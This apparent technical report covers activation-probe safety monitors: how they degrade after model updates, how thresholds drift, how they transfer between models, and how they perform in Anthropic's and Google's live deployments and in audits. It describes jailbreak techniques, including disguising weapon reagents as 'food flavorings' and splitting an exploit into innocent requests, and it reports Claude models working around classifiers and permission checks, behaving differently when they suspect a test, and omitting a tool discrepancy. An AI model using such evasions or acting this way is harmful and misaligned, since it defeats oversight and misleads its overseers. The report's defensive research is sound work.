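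The evidence is narrower than the number of cells makes it look, because all 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from eight sets of trained weights, four per model. Duan did repeat one kind of fine-tuning with different random seeds and got similar results. Tsatsos found much smaller losses from heavier training, probably in part because Tsatsos averaged over eight tokens and chose a good layer, while Duan read one token at six fixed layers. Nearly half of Duan's large drops came from the personal-information probe, which was the least accurate to begin with.

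Retraining a probe on the updated model's activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. The activations still contained the information, as in the sketch, but along a different direction from the one the old probe used.

### Predicting and repairing the loss

Operators with many probes can use a predictor to decide which ones to test first after an update, though it can't replace the tests. Duan trained one to estimate how much performance a probe would lose, using information available before testing, such as the kind of update, the layer, the probe's original accuracy and the distance between the two groups of activations. On a family of updates that was not in its training data, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual losses, compared with 0.58 for the best simple table of past averages. On a model that was not in its training data, the advantage almost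 disappeared (0.67 against 0.64).

Duan's repair, called label-free realignment, converts the new model's activations back into the old model's coordinates. The operator runs the same unlabelled prompts through both models and fits a map A that brings each new activation x′ close to the old activation x for the same prompt. One common way is to minimise

Σ ‖A x′ − x‖²

The old probe then scores A x′ instead of x′. If the update had rotated every activation 30° anticlockwise, as in the sketch, A would be a 30° clockwise rotation and the probe would give exactly the same scores as before the update.

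In a separate test with 216 cells, 105 needed no repair and realignment repaired the other 111. A cell counted as repaired if realignment recovered at least half of the lost AUROC, a lenient standard, but it typically recovered much more. Probes for personal information had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC and returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Maps fitted to shuffled pairs of activations made the probes worse, so the improvement depended on matching the two models.

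These results concern only how well a probe ranks requests. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested what happens to the threshold and found that a probe can do well on Duan's criteria and still be unusable.

### When the threshold stops working

Shire and Kim set probe thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then applied 16 published updates to open models. They tested two of the updates on a second dataset, for a total of 18 cases. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 cases and fell by more than half in one. AUROC never changed by more than 0.006, and no probe was stale by Duan's criteria.

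The false positive rate rose most when Mistral-7B went from base model to assistant, from 1.01% to 15.12%. On a million harmless requests, an operator would have had about 150,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. With the next version of the same assistant, the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 74% to 37%, even though AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. Operators would quickly notice the extra false alarms, but they could easily mistake a drop in alerts for a drop in harmful requests.

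Updates to models that were already assistants usually had milder effects, and six of eight kept the false positive rate within a factor of two. This fits the OLMo result. However, the input was plain text for the base models and chat-formatted text for the assistants, so the format may also have contributed to the difference.

A simple shift in scores can cause this kind of failure. Suppose harmless scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update adds 1 to every score, harmful and harmless alike, the ranking and the AUROC stay exactly the same. But the threshold is now only 1.33 standard deviations above the harmless average, and it flags 9%. In general, the false positive rate is approximately

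1 − Φ((T − μ) / σ)

where T is the threshold, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of harmless scores on the updated model, and Φ is the normal distribution function.

Shire and Kim used this formula on stored harmless prompts to check for damage without new labels. Across 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer, the check flagged 92% of those where the false positive rate had at least doubled or halved, and cleared 90% of the rest. A check based on AUROC flagged 2% of the combinations with such a change. Counting how many stored prompts exceeded the threshold worked about as well as the formula, flagging 94% and clearing 89%, and is easier to explain to whoever approves a release.

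Resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts brought the average false positive rate to within 2% of its target in all nine cases Shire and Kim reported, but it cannot restore lost accuracy. After the first Mistral update, the probe with its reset threshold caught 35% of harmful prompts in one dataset, compared with 40% before.

After realigning a probe, an operator should still set a new threshold. The false positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests when the realignment map was fitted by a form of least squares, and in 13 when the map was restricted to rotations.

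### Numerical noise in the serving system

A probe's score can change even when the model's weights stay the same. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each sum rounds down, but adding the two 0.4s first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. The order in which a GPU adds numbers may depend on how many requests are in the batch, so one user's activations can depend slightly on how busy the service is.

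*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (September 2026) measured how changes in serving configuration affect 768 probes for three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each probe was trained on one configuration and then run on others, with batches of 4, 8 or 16 and three number formats (float32, float16 and bfloat16, from most to least precise). Its author, Khatri, also wrote the Undercurrent paper and has a commercial interest in showing that probes are robust.

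The next table compares the average change in accuracy with the share of individual verdicts that changed between two runs.

| What the probe read | Change in accuracy, percentage points | Verdicts that changed | Changed where the text matched | Changed where the text differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 0.04 | 0.08% | 0.08% | – |
| 5th generated token | 0.18 | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
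| 10th generated token | 0.23 | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th generated token | 0.31 | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

The change in accuracy understated the number of changed verdicts by a factor of two at the prompt and nine at the 20th token, because corrected errors partly offset new ones. If 154 verdicts out of 10,000 go from right to wrong and 122 go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only 0.32 percentage points. The operator's totals would look stable, although 276 requests would be treated differently.

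Most of the changes in verdicts came from differences in the generated text. Rounding can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the answers diverge from there. With bfloat16, changing only the batch size left a quarter of the answers with a different token by the 20th position. With float32, it changed none of 201,960 verdicts. This kind of noise should therefore have little effect on a probe that reads only the prompt.

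The noise did not bias the probes toward either verdict, and AUROC changed by at most 0.05 percentage points. This is good evidence that small rounding errors barely affect a probe's performance, but the tests covered only spam and positive film reviews. Safety probes with strict thresholds may have more cases close to the boundary, and production services often use much larger batches than those tested.

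One combination, Gemma-3-4B in float16, failed completely because it produced activations too large for the format, which the software recorded as "not a number". In most programming languages, testing whether such a value is above a threshold returns false, so a monitor that doesn't check for invalid values would let every request through. An operator should treat invalid activations as a failed check.

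Serving engines can make results independent of the batch, but this slows them considerably. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed this guarantee cut the whole batch's throughput by 56%. For investigations, recomputing activations from the stored text is more efficient, as long as the model reads the original answer instead of generating a new one.

### Moving a probe to another model

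When an operator switches to an unrelated model, the activations may not even have the same length. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe activations by their angles to a shared set of example prompts, called anchors. If a₁ to a_k are the anchors' activations, the new description of an activation x is a list of k angles:

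r_i = arccos( x·a_i / (‖x‖ ‖a_i‖) )

In the sketch, the angle between (3, 2) and an anchor at (1, 2) is about 30°, and it stays the same if both rotate together. The list also has k entries whatever the model's size. Bakker and Louizos joined the activations of all layers before measuring the angles, so they didn't have to match layers between models. A probe trained on these angles in one model can run on another without new labels.

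The October 2026 results varied a good deal by task. For each new model, the researchers picked the source probe that had transferred best among the models they already had.

| What the probe predicted | Trained on the same model, AUROC | Moved from another model, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, BeaverTails | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe answers, Toxic-chat | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Whether a maths solution will be correct | 0.818 | 0.780 |
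| Correct option, MMLU exam questions | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Correct option, TruthfulQA | 0.891 | 0.731 |

Ordinary probes moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, whose activations have the same number of dimensions, scored at chance on the trivia tasks, so the angles clearly helped there. But on GPT-OSS-20B, a model outside the original group, the transferred maths probe scored 0.524, barely better than guessing. A probe trained on that model reached 0.787, so the information was present and only the transfer had failed. An operator would have needed labelled examples from the new model to detect the failure.

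Bakker and Louizos also repeated part of Duan's test on XSTest. After fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary probes lost 0.05 to 0.08 AUROC, while their method, applied to six layers together, lost at most 0.012. Angles measured at one layer at a time lost 0.065 to 0.13, more than ordinary probes. This suggests that combining layers contributed much of the robustness, so an ordinary probe using the same six layers would have been a fairer comparison.

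In a November 2026 reply, *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun tested a simpler method. They ran 600 unlabelled sentences through two models and fitted the rotation that best matched the two models' activations. Across six models, this beat the anchor method by 0.11 to 0.19 AUROC, depending on the probe. With the threshold set to flag 5% of safe XSTest prompts, a transferred probe caught 81% of unsafe ones, compared with 86% for a probe trained on the new model. The operator can apply the rotation to the probe's weights in advance, so the method adds no work per request. Alpman works at RuneLab.ai, which published the method, so independent replication would be useful here too.

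More flexible maps matched the 600 sentences more closely but transferred probes less well. These maps reduce average error by shrinking directions that vary little in ordinary text, and a probe may depend on those directions. The same effect may explain why least-squares maps did worse than rotations in Shire and Kim's threshold tests.

Transfer was weaker for properties of the model's own behaviour. The AUROC of a probe for sycophancy (changing an answer to agree with the user) fell from 0.82 to 0.62, or from 0.78 to 0.71 with a simpler design. Part of the reason is that two models may give in to the user on different prompts, so the old labels are wrong for the new model. This is a serious limitation for probes for deception or sabotage.

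Transferring a probe without labels has limited value because labels for these tasks are easy to obtain. On four tasks, a probe transferred from a single model performed about as well as one trained on 4 to 57 labelled examples from the new model. Alpman and Altun recommend retraining whenever the original labelled texts are available. Transfer is mainly useful to operators who have deleted those texts or are not allowed to share them.

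Feature dictionaries sometimes survive an update too. In earlier work that Tsatsos reviews, a dictionary trained on the base version of Mistral-7B preserved 98.85% of the chat version's performance at predicting text, compared with 99.01% for a dictionary trained on the chat version. The same approach worked poorly on an early Gemma model. Another study found that old features stay relevant after fine-tuning but activate in different patterns, so any threshold on a feature would need to be rechecked.

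### What an operator would need

None of these experiments followed a live service through a release. The conclusions below are inferred from them and may need revision once operators publish their own experience.

An operator should retest every monitor before deploying a new version of the model, even if the version differs only by fine-tuning. A shorter check is justified when only the quantization changes. The test should use the monitor's deployed threshold and count flags on harmless and harmful prompts separately, since AUROC missed nearly all the threshold failures. It should also compare the old and new verdicts on each request, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the totals.

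Checking whether a change has raised a monitor's false positive rate requires a stored set of harmless prompts, and a lower rate requires a larger set. At a rate of 1%, 1,000 prompts should produce about 10 flags, with random variation of about 3, so the operator could notice a doubling but not a rise of a third. At 0.01%, the operator would need 100,000 prompts to expect 10 flags. The prompts should also resemble the service's own traffic. When Alpman and Altun set a threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts from one source, it flagged 31% of the safe prompts in XSTest.

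The labelled training text is the most useful thing to keep for repairs, because the operator can run it through any future model and train a new probe. Stored activations from the old model cannot replace the text, but they are necessary for realignment if the old model will no longer be available, so the operator has to collect them before retiring it. They take up little space, about 10 megabytes for 600 sentences with one activation each from a layer 8,192 numbers wide.

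Each stored score should include the versions of the model, any fine-tuned weights, the probe and the serving engine, as well as the layer, threshold, number format and chat format. If the number of flags doubles overnight, an engineer without this record cannot easily tell whether the users or the software changed.

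## Reports from probes running on live traffic

In December 2025 Anthropic ran a probe on a month of live traffic to its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a text classifier, and the two together marked 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal. These rates can only be measured on live traffic, because no test set has quite the same mix of requests as a public service. Anthropic needed about a year of redesign to achieve these rates.

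### From separate classifiers to the model's own activations

Anthropic's first system, announced in February 2025, used two additional language models to protect Claude. One read the user's prompt and the other read Claude's answer. Anthropic trained both on synthetic text generated from a "constitution", a list of rules that allows, for example, help with college chemistry homework but not with making chemical weapons. The main aim was to stop universal jailbreaks, attack methods that work on many dangerous questions.

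Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the original Constitutional Classifiers system cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but increased compute use by 23.7%. The system also made Claude refuse more often, by 0.38 percentage points according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

Much of the extra computation duplicated work that Claude had already done in reading the prompt. Later in 2025, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) tested two ways to reuse that work. The first was to train linear probes on Claude's activations, and the second was to retrain a copy of the model's last layer to classify prompts as harmful or not. The tests covered only prompts, which make up most of the tokens a service processes.

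They trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them seeking information about biological weapons. The harmful test prompts included about 2,500 that people had written while attacking other Claude models. The researchers compared each method with separate classifiers of several sizes:

| Monitor | Extra computing, as a share of the main model's | Separate classifier with similar accuracy |
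|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | about 0.1% | worse than the smallest, which costs 0.6% |
| EMA probe | about 0.1% | between those costing 2% and 9% |
| Suffix probe | 3% | between those costing 2% and 9% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | the one costing 25% |

The suffix probe adds a question about biological harm after the prompt and reads the last token, much like the prompted probing tested on GPT-4o. Most of the figures in the middle column are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the real architecture secret. The accuracy measure suited production better than ordinary AUROC, because it covered only false positive rates from 0.1% to 10% and weighted the low end of that range as heavily as the high end.

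Cunningham, Peng and colleagues then used the low-compute monitors as filters for a classifier as large as the main model. Using either the EMA probe or the retrained layer this way cut compute more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy.

These results do not show that the probes would withstand an attacker who targeted them. The people who wrote the test attacks had been trying to beat other classifiers on other models and knew nothing about the probes. The study warns that probes might do worse under direct attack, partly because they depend on the model the attacker is manipulating.

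### Reading the answer together with the prompt

Anthropic also had to change what its classifiers read. Attackers had persuaded Claude to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so the answer on its own looked like a harmless recipe. Others split a dangerous question across the functions of a computer program and told Claude to reassemble it. Such tricks can make the answers worse, and some jailbreaks lowered a model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, from 74% to 32%. Others did less damage, so an operator can't rely on jailbreaks to make the answers useless.

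*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. It can therefore use the instruction to say "food flavorings" to identify what the recipe is for. The change cut the rate of serious jailbreaks by more than half but increased computation by another 50%.

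To reduce the compute required, they built a cascade with a smaller exchange classifier in front of a larger one. Finally, they replaced the smaller classifier with a probe.

### Training a probe to judge an unfinished answer

The probe scores every token because it must be able to stop an answer partway through, but its training labels apply only to complete exchanges. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one goes on to give instructions for a weapon. Ordinary training labels every token of that exchange harmful and every token of the other harmless, which teaches the probe to give the shared paragraph a 50% chance of being harmful.

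Two changes deal with this. The first, logit smoothing, averages the probe's raw scores (logits) over the last M tokens:

z̄_t = (1/M) Σ z_j, with the sum running from j = t − M + 1 to t

The best window was about 16 tokens. If one odd token scores 8 and the other 15 each score −1, the average is −0.44, which still counts as harmless. If all 16 tokens score 2, the average is 2, which counts as harmful. In deployment, the probe replaces this window with an exponential moving average, which requires storing only one number.

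The second change is a softmax-weighted loss. Training still penalises a wrong probability at each token, but the penalty now depends on how harmful the probe considers that point in the text:

loss = Σ_t w_t · BCE(y, σ(z̄_t)), where w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s/τ)

Here y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, BCE is the same loss used for ordinary probes, and τ, which was set to 1, controls how strongly the high scores dominate. Take an exchange with only three smoothed scores, −4, −4 and 3:

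| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Softmax-weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.69 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.03 | 3.04 |

With equal weights, training mostly penalizes the probe for giving a low score to the harmless opening of a harmful exchange. The weighted version gives that opening almost no weight and heavily penalizes a high score in a harmless exchange, which in live use would have cut off a legitimate answer.

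Smoothing and weighting together worked better than either alone. Reading every layer of the model also helped. A probe that read every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, with its threshold set to flag 0.1% of ordinary chatbot conversations, missed about 1.4% of roughly 7,000 jailbreak attempts. It almost matched a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but flagged more harmless scientific requests.

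The probe's scores on jailbreak attempts were less correlated with those of the Haiku classifier than the scores of two text classifiers were with each other, even though the probe was trained on labels from a text classifier. This makes the probe useful alongside a text classifier, as well as a substitute that needs less compute. Anthropic also argues that internal activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than the model's output. Low correlation does not establish that, and the 2025 study had raised the opposite possibility.

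### The month on Sonnet 4.5

In the finished system, the probe reads every exchange while Claude is writing. If its score passes a threshold, the Haiku classifier reads the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores:

z_final = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the result is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25. With an assumed refusal threshold of zero, the classifier's score would outweigh the probe's and the answer would continue. Because the final decision still includes the probe's score, an attacker who reaches the second stage has to evade both monitors at once, while below the first threshold only the probe's score is used.

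Out of every million exchanges, about 55,000 went to the second stage and 500 received a refusal verdict. The second stage cleared more than 99% of what the probe sent it. The probe raises too many false alarms to be allowed to refuse requests by itself, but here a false alarm only means that a small model also reads the exchange.

Anthropic describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries". The research paper defines it as the share of all production queries refused, and some of the refused queries may have been real attempts to get dangerous information. Refusals of harmless queries can't outnumber all refusals, so the false positive rate was at most about 0.05%. If 100 exchanges in a million were harmful, as in the earlier example, at least 400 of the 500 refusals in that million would have been mistakes.

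The paper also calls the test a shadow deployment, which implies that users never saw these refusals. Attackers therefore had no reason to change their approach, so the month of testing doesn't show how they would have adapted.

### Two sets of headline figures

*Constitutional Classifiers++* has two different abstracts. The one on the conference website claims a 5.4-fold reduction in computation and a refusal rate of 0.036%, while the one in the conference proceedings claims a 40-fold reduction and a rate of 0.05%. A comparison in the full paper shows that they describe different systems. The rates below are converted to rates per million.

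| System | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per million red-team queries | Refusals per million live queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 730 |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 380 |
| Two text classifiers in a cascade | 27.8 | 8.8 | 360 |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 500 |

The 5.4-fold saving (150 divided by 27.8) is for the cascade without a probe. That version of the paper includes probes only as an experiment at the end. The 40-fold saving (150 divided by 3.5, rounded down) is for the system with the probe. Both savings are measured against the design that uses the most compute. The probe system's saving is about 29-fold compared with the first design and about 8-fold compared with the cascade it replaced. The paper also mentions a 100-fold saving, which comes from an offline test on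 conversations about weapons and uses a different baseline.

The overhead relative to the model itself matters more to an operator than any of these ratios. Anthropic puts this overhead at roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4, down from 23.7% for the original system.

Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in refusals, from the 0.38% of queries it reported for its first system in 2025 to 0.05% for the system with a probe. But a later implementation of the first system's design refused only 0.073%, and compared with that the drop is 32%. The cascade without a probe refused even fewer queries, 0.036%. Anthropic measured each system after its own launch, so changes in the traffic may explain the difference. Still, these figures don't suggest that the probe reduced refusals, and its clear benefit was that it used less compute.

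### Paying people to break it

Anthropic paid outside red-teamers up to $35,000 for a jailbreak. They tried to get the model to answer eight dangerous questions, and an attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained more than five answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model would give. They found one such attack, after 30 hours of work, in an estimated total of 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts. Nobody found an attack that worked on all eight questions.

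This is much better evidence than the 2025 study had, since the attackers were working against the system itself. It is weaker evidence that the probe made the system more secure than its predecessor. If red-teamers had found serious jailbreaks at the same rate as against the cascade without a probe, they would have averaged 1.7 in 198,000 attempts. If attempts are independent, the chance of finding one or none would then be about 48%. Even at the first design's rate, it would be about 12%. The result fits well with a more robust system, but also with an equally robust one that is 8 times cheaper to run, which would be a good enough reason to use it.

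Some of the jailbreaks found during development succeeded because bugs in the surrounding infrastructure let harmful requests through, not because the classifiers misclassified them. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues conclude that reliable infrastructure is a security requirement. This agrees with the experiment in which storing evidence by row released hundreds of harmful answers.

They also found it faster to recompute activations during training than to save and reload them. Moving saved activations between kinds of memory took far longer than running the model a second time, and one run could train several probes at once. An operator may therefore not need a large store of activations just to train probes.

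### Probes in later Claude models

The first live Anthropic probes covered in this report were meant to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In February 2026 Anthropic added probes for cyber misuse. Cyber Security News reported six, which read the activations of Claude Opus 4.6 as it generates text. Anthropic said it might also block seemingly malicious traffic in real time, and warned in Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) that this would "create friction for legitimate research". Fortune (2026) described the same probes as a way to manage the risk of a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software.

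By June the probes were part of a system that blocks requests. According to SC Media, Claude Fable 5, a more capable model, launched with a first stage that screens activations and a second in which a classifier makes the final decision on cyber requests. When a request is flagged, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it, so the user doesn't simply get a refusal. This makes false alarms less harmful, and Anthropic accepted more of them. Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and sometimes caught benign requests.

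SOCRadar, a security company, cites an early figure from Anthropic that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never switched to the weaker model. Up to 50,000 sessions per million may therefore have switched, compared with 500 refusals per million on Sonnet 4.5. Most of that hundredfold gap could come from counting sessions rather than exchanges. A session can contain many exchanges, and at 0.05% per exchange, about 1% of 20-exchange sessions would trigger the monitor at least once. The Fable 5 classifiers also covered more subjects, including cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers.

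Anthropic chose a very broad classifier for biology instead of waiting for more precise ones. It estimates that waiting would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Over the following weeks, it rewrote the classifier's constitution to allow benign uses. For cybersecurity, it published a list of what the classifiers are and aren't meant to block. Outsiders need such a list to judge a false alarm rate, because a blocked request is an error only if the policy allows it.

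Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) describes the current arrangement in the most detail. A probe screens all traffic and escalates anything that appears related to cybersecurity. The probe and a language-model classifier then jointly assess the escalated traffic, as on Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic weighted the training data towards long agent tasks, which it considers the main route to widespread abuse. The policy allows users to look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs, because people who attack software often lack its source code.

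Anthropic measured false alarms by taking cyber-related traffic from two earlier models and having a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5 but more than Claude Opus 5, a less capable model with looser safeguards. These sessions are a better test than synthetic questions because they come from people doing real work.

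The system caught every harmful example in Anthropic's own coverage test. That mainly means the test has become too easy to reveal remaining weaknesses, so attacks on the system are more informative. In one internal test, an automated attacker gets 400 calls to the model, is told when a request is blocked, and can go back and try another approach. This lets it adapt to the monitor, unlike the attacker in Reflection AI's experiment. Fable 5.1 held up about as well as Fable 5.

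Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, spent about 74 hours trying to reproduce known exploits with Fable 5.1, sending more than 6,500 requests. Fable 5.1 never produced a complete working exploit by itself. In four sessions, the testers got one by splitting the job into innocent-looking requests and having a weaker model supply the critical steps. The requests to Fable 5.1 in those sessions did not include the target or the overall aim. When the testers stated the aim, the safeguards blocked them.

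These sessions point to a limit that better probes would not remove. A probe reads the activations a model computes from a single conversation. If an attacker asks for a file-handling utility in one conversation and a networking script in another, there may be no trace of the attack in the activations from either. Detecting it requires linking a user's requests across conversations, and even that fails if the attacker uses another company's model for the incriminating part.

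Anthropic's live evidence almost entirely concerns misuse by users, so good results on weapons and hacking requests are not live evidence for deception probes. For misconduct by Claude itself, the same card describes an offline pipeline whose main monitor is Claude Opus 4.8. That pipeline found Claude working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions.

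### What Google has disclosed

Google also runs probes on live traffic, but has published much less about how they perform there. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* says in its abstract that the research informed the successful deployment of "misuse mitigation probes in user-facing instances of Gemini", and its introduction specifies that the probes monitor for cyber attacks. The acknowledgements credit a separate team at Google with adding them to the production systems.

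The paper's main text does not report what share of Gemini's traffic the probes run on, their error rates on that traffic, or what Google does when a probe flags something. It says only that a high score can trigger some mitigation in place of normal generation. It also does not say whether the deployed probe is the one that did best in the experiments, so the offline error rates may be for a different design.

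The selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts offline, which is the closest figure to a live false alarm rate. The data for these prompts included real user traffic with personal information removed, so the figure is more realistic than one from synthetic prompts alone. At that rate, the probe would flag 7,000 requests in a million, compared with the 55,000 that Anthropic's probe escalated and the 500 that its whole system refused.

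Google (2026) describes its monitoring after launch as a combination of automated systems and human reviews. Probes could, for example, help select which conversations a language model examines or which accounts a person investigates. Without knowing how the probes are used, an outsider cannot tell what "successful" means. It might mean that they catch a lot of misuse, or only that they run without slowing Gemini down.

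### Other users

The known uses outside these two companies' public chat services vary. OpenAI uses probes as the first layer of monitoring for its own agents, on internal traffic. Rakuten uses a feature-based detector to find personal data. This detector is easier to evaluate on live traffic than one for weapons or sabotage, because a reviewer can recognise a telephone number on sight and most people who type one are not trying to hide it from the detector.

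### Looking for the harm that nobody flagged

A live report can show what a monitor costs to run, how often it interrupts people, and whether it keeps working under real load, because the operator can measure all of these from its own logs. The operator cannot measure the false negative rate this way. If Anthropic's probe had missed half of all dangerous requests in December 2025, the shares of requests escalated and refused could have been the same.

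One of the tests for Fable 5.1 has this gap. To see how the classifiers treat searches for software vulnerabilities, Anthropic sampled traffic using its monitoring probes and had a language model grade it. This finds relevant conversations efficiently and works well for measuring false alarms among them. But the sample leaves out any conversation that the probes failed to recognise, so the test can't count it as a miss.

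A random sample of unflagged traffic avoids that bias but has to be very large. Suppose 100 exchanges in a million are harmful and the monitor misses 10 of them. A reviewer who reads 10,000 random unflagged exchanges has only about a 10% chance of seeing a missed one. To show with 95% confidence that misses are below 10 per million, the operator would have to review about 300,000 exchanges and find none harmful.

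People could not read that many exchanges, and users would reasonably object if they did. A language model could, but it would make some errors of its own and use the computing that the probe was meant to save. Running it on a small, fixed share of unflagged traffic would limit the computing needed and let the evidence build up over months. The operator could also sample more heavily from exchanges that scored just below the threshold, where misses are probably most common. That would find ordinary mistakes sooner, but it would not find an attack designed to push the probe's score far below the threshold.

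## Case reports of audits and incident investigations

Most documented uses of learned features and circuit tracing on production models are offline. The most detailed published accounts come from Anthropic and cover pre-release audits and an investigation of incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests.

### Awareness of testing in Claude Sonnet 4.5

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in the test than in use. As training progressed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 increasingly described test scenarios as tests, and it rarely took harmful actions when it did so. Excluding those runs from the evaluation would solve the problem only if the model always wrote down its suspicion. In September 2025 Anthropic therefore searched the model's activations for unwritten suspicion, as part of what it believed was the first white-box audit of a frontier model before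 release.

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer, ran the same scenarios through an early version and the final version of the model, and ranked the features by how much their average values grew. On 100 invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, a feature for fake or suspicious content grew the most. The researchers measured features only on the prompts for these scenarios, so the features could not have been responding to the model's own remarks about being in a test. Features for fictional content, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety also reached the top ten on at least one set of misconduct tests.

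The same top-ten lists also include features for JavaScript code, word fragments and colons in data files. A person had to decide which features mattered and could easily have overlooked a dangerous one with a dull label.

To find out whether the suspicion affected behaviour, the researchers suppressed it by changing the activation x at every token to

x′ = x − c·d

where d is the direction to suppress and c sets the strength. They tried ten features and four directions made by subtracting the activations of contrasting prompts, such as one about an AI "undergoing testing" and one about an AI talking to a user. They tuned c by hand to change behaviour as much as possible without garbling the text.

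| Model, on the 100 scenarios | Misaligned actions | Remarks that the scenario is a test |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, unchanged | 0% | over 80% |
| Sonnet 4.5, one of the 14 directions suppressed | 0% to 9% | fewer for every direction |
| Sonnet 4.5, one of ten random features suppressed | 0% | somewhat fewer |
| Claude Sonnet 4, the previous model | about 11% | – |

The ten random features are an important control, because any strong enough disturbance might make a model misbehave. None of these features caused misbehavior. However, the researchers matched them in size only to the ten chosen features, so they are a less exact control for the four contrast directions. The effect also varied between tests. Misaligned actions rose from none to one or a few in 50 on a test of research sabotage but stayed at zero on a test of financial crime.

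Anthropic concluded that awareness of testing explained some but not all of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour, since the model never did worse than Sonnet 4 on these scenarios. This reading is reasonable, though a suppressed direction might also encode some of the model's ethical caution. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, because neither the contrasting prompts nor the feature labels refer to ethics, but cannot rule it out.

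The features that were useful in the audit would have made a poor monitor. The researchers used the values of four features to predict which of 1,000 answers from an earlier version of the model were misaligned. Among answers that did not mention a test, the predictions were only slightly better than chance. The features still worked for the audit because it required only an average difference over 100 scenarios, not accurate predictions for individual answers.

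### Turning an activation into text and back

Much of the work in that audit went into finding and labelling features. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, produces readable text directly. It consists of two models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation, inserted in its prompt where a word would normally go, and writes an explanation of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor sees only that explanation and tries to reproduce the activation. If h is the activation, z the explanation and R(z) the reconstruction, training minimises the average of

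‖h − R(z)‖²

The researchers report the quality of the reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the NLA) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The NLAs in the study reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8.

Training has two stages. In the first, Claude Opus 4.5 reads many snippets of text and guesses what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to produce these guesses from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce activations from the guesses. This already gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. In the second stage, the verbalizer writes its own explanations and gets a higher reward the closer the reconstruction is to the original activation, while the reconstructor trains on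 the same explanations. In some early runs without the first stage, the verbalizer produced garbled text even as the FVE rose.

This process doesn't reward explanations for being true, and the two models could in principle develop a private code. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words, though individual sentences may still be false.

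### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

The clearest success of NLAs in the Opus 4.6 audit was helping to explain why early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In five such transcripts, the NLA explanations referred to the language of the eventual answer long before the model began answering, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. The auditors therefore suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer. They searched the training data and found such examples. Nobody had thought of this hypothesis before the NLA was used, and the search confirmed it without relying on the NLA.

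In a second case, the auditors rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool. An attribution graph supported this, with a feature for numbers ending in 91 outweighing one for numbers ending in 92. Some explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The auditors took this to mean that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive, though this interpretation depends on a few ambiguous sentences.

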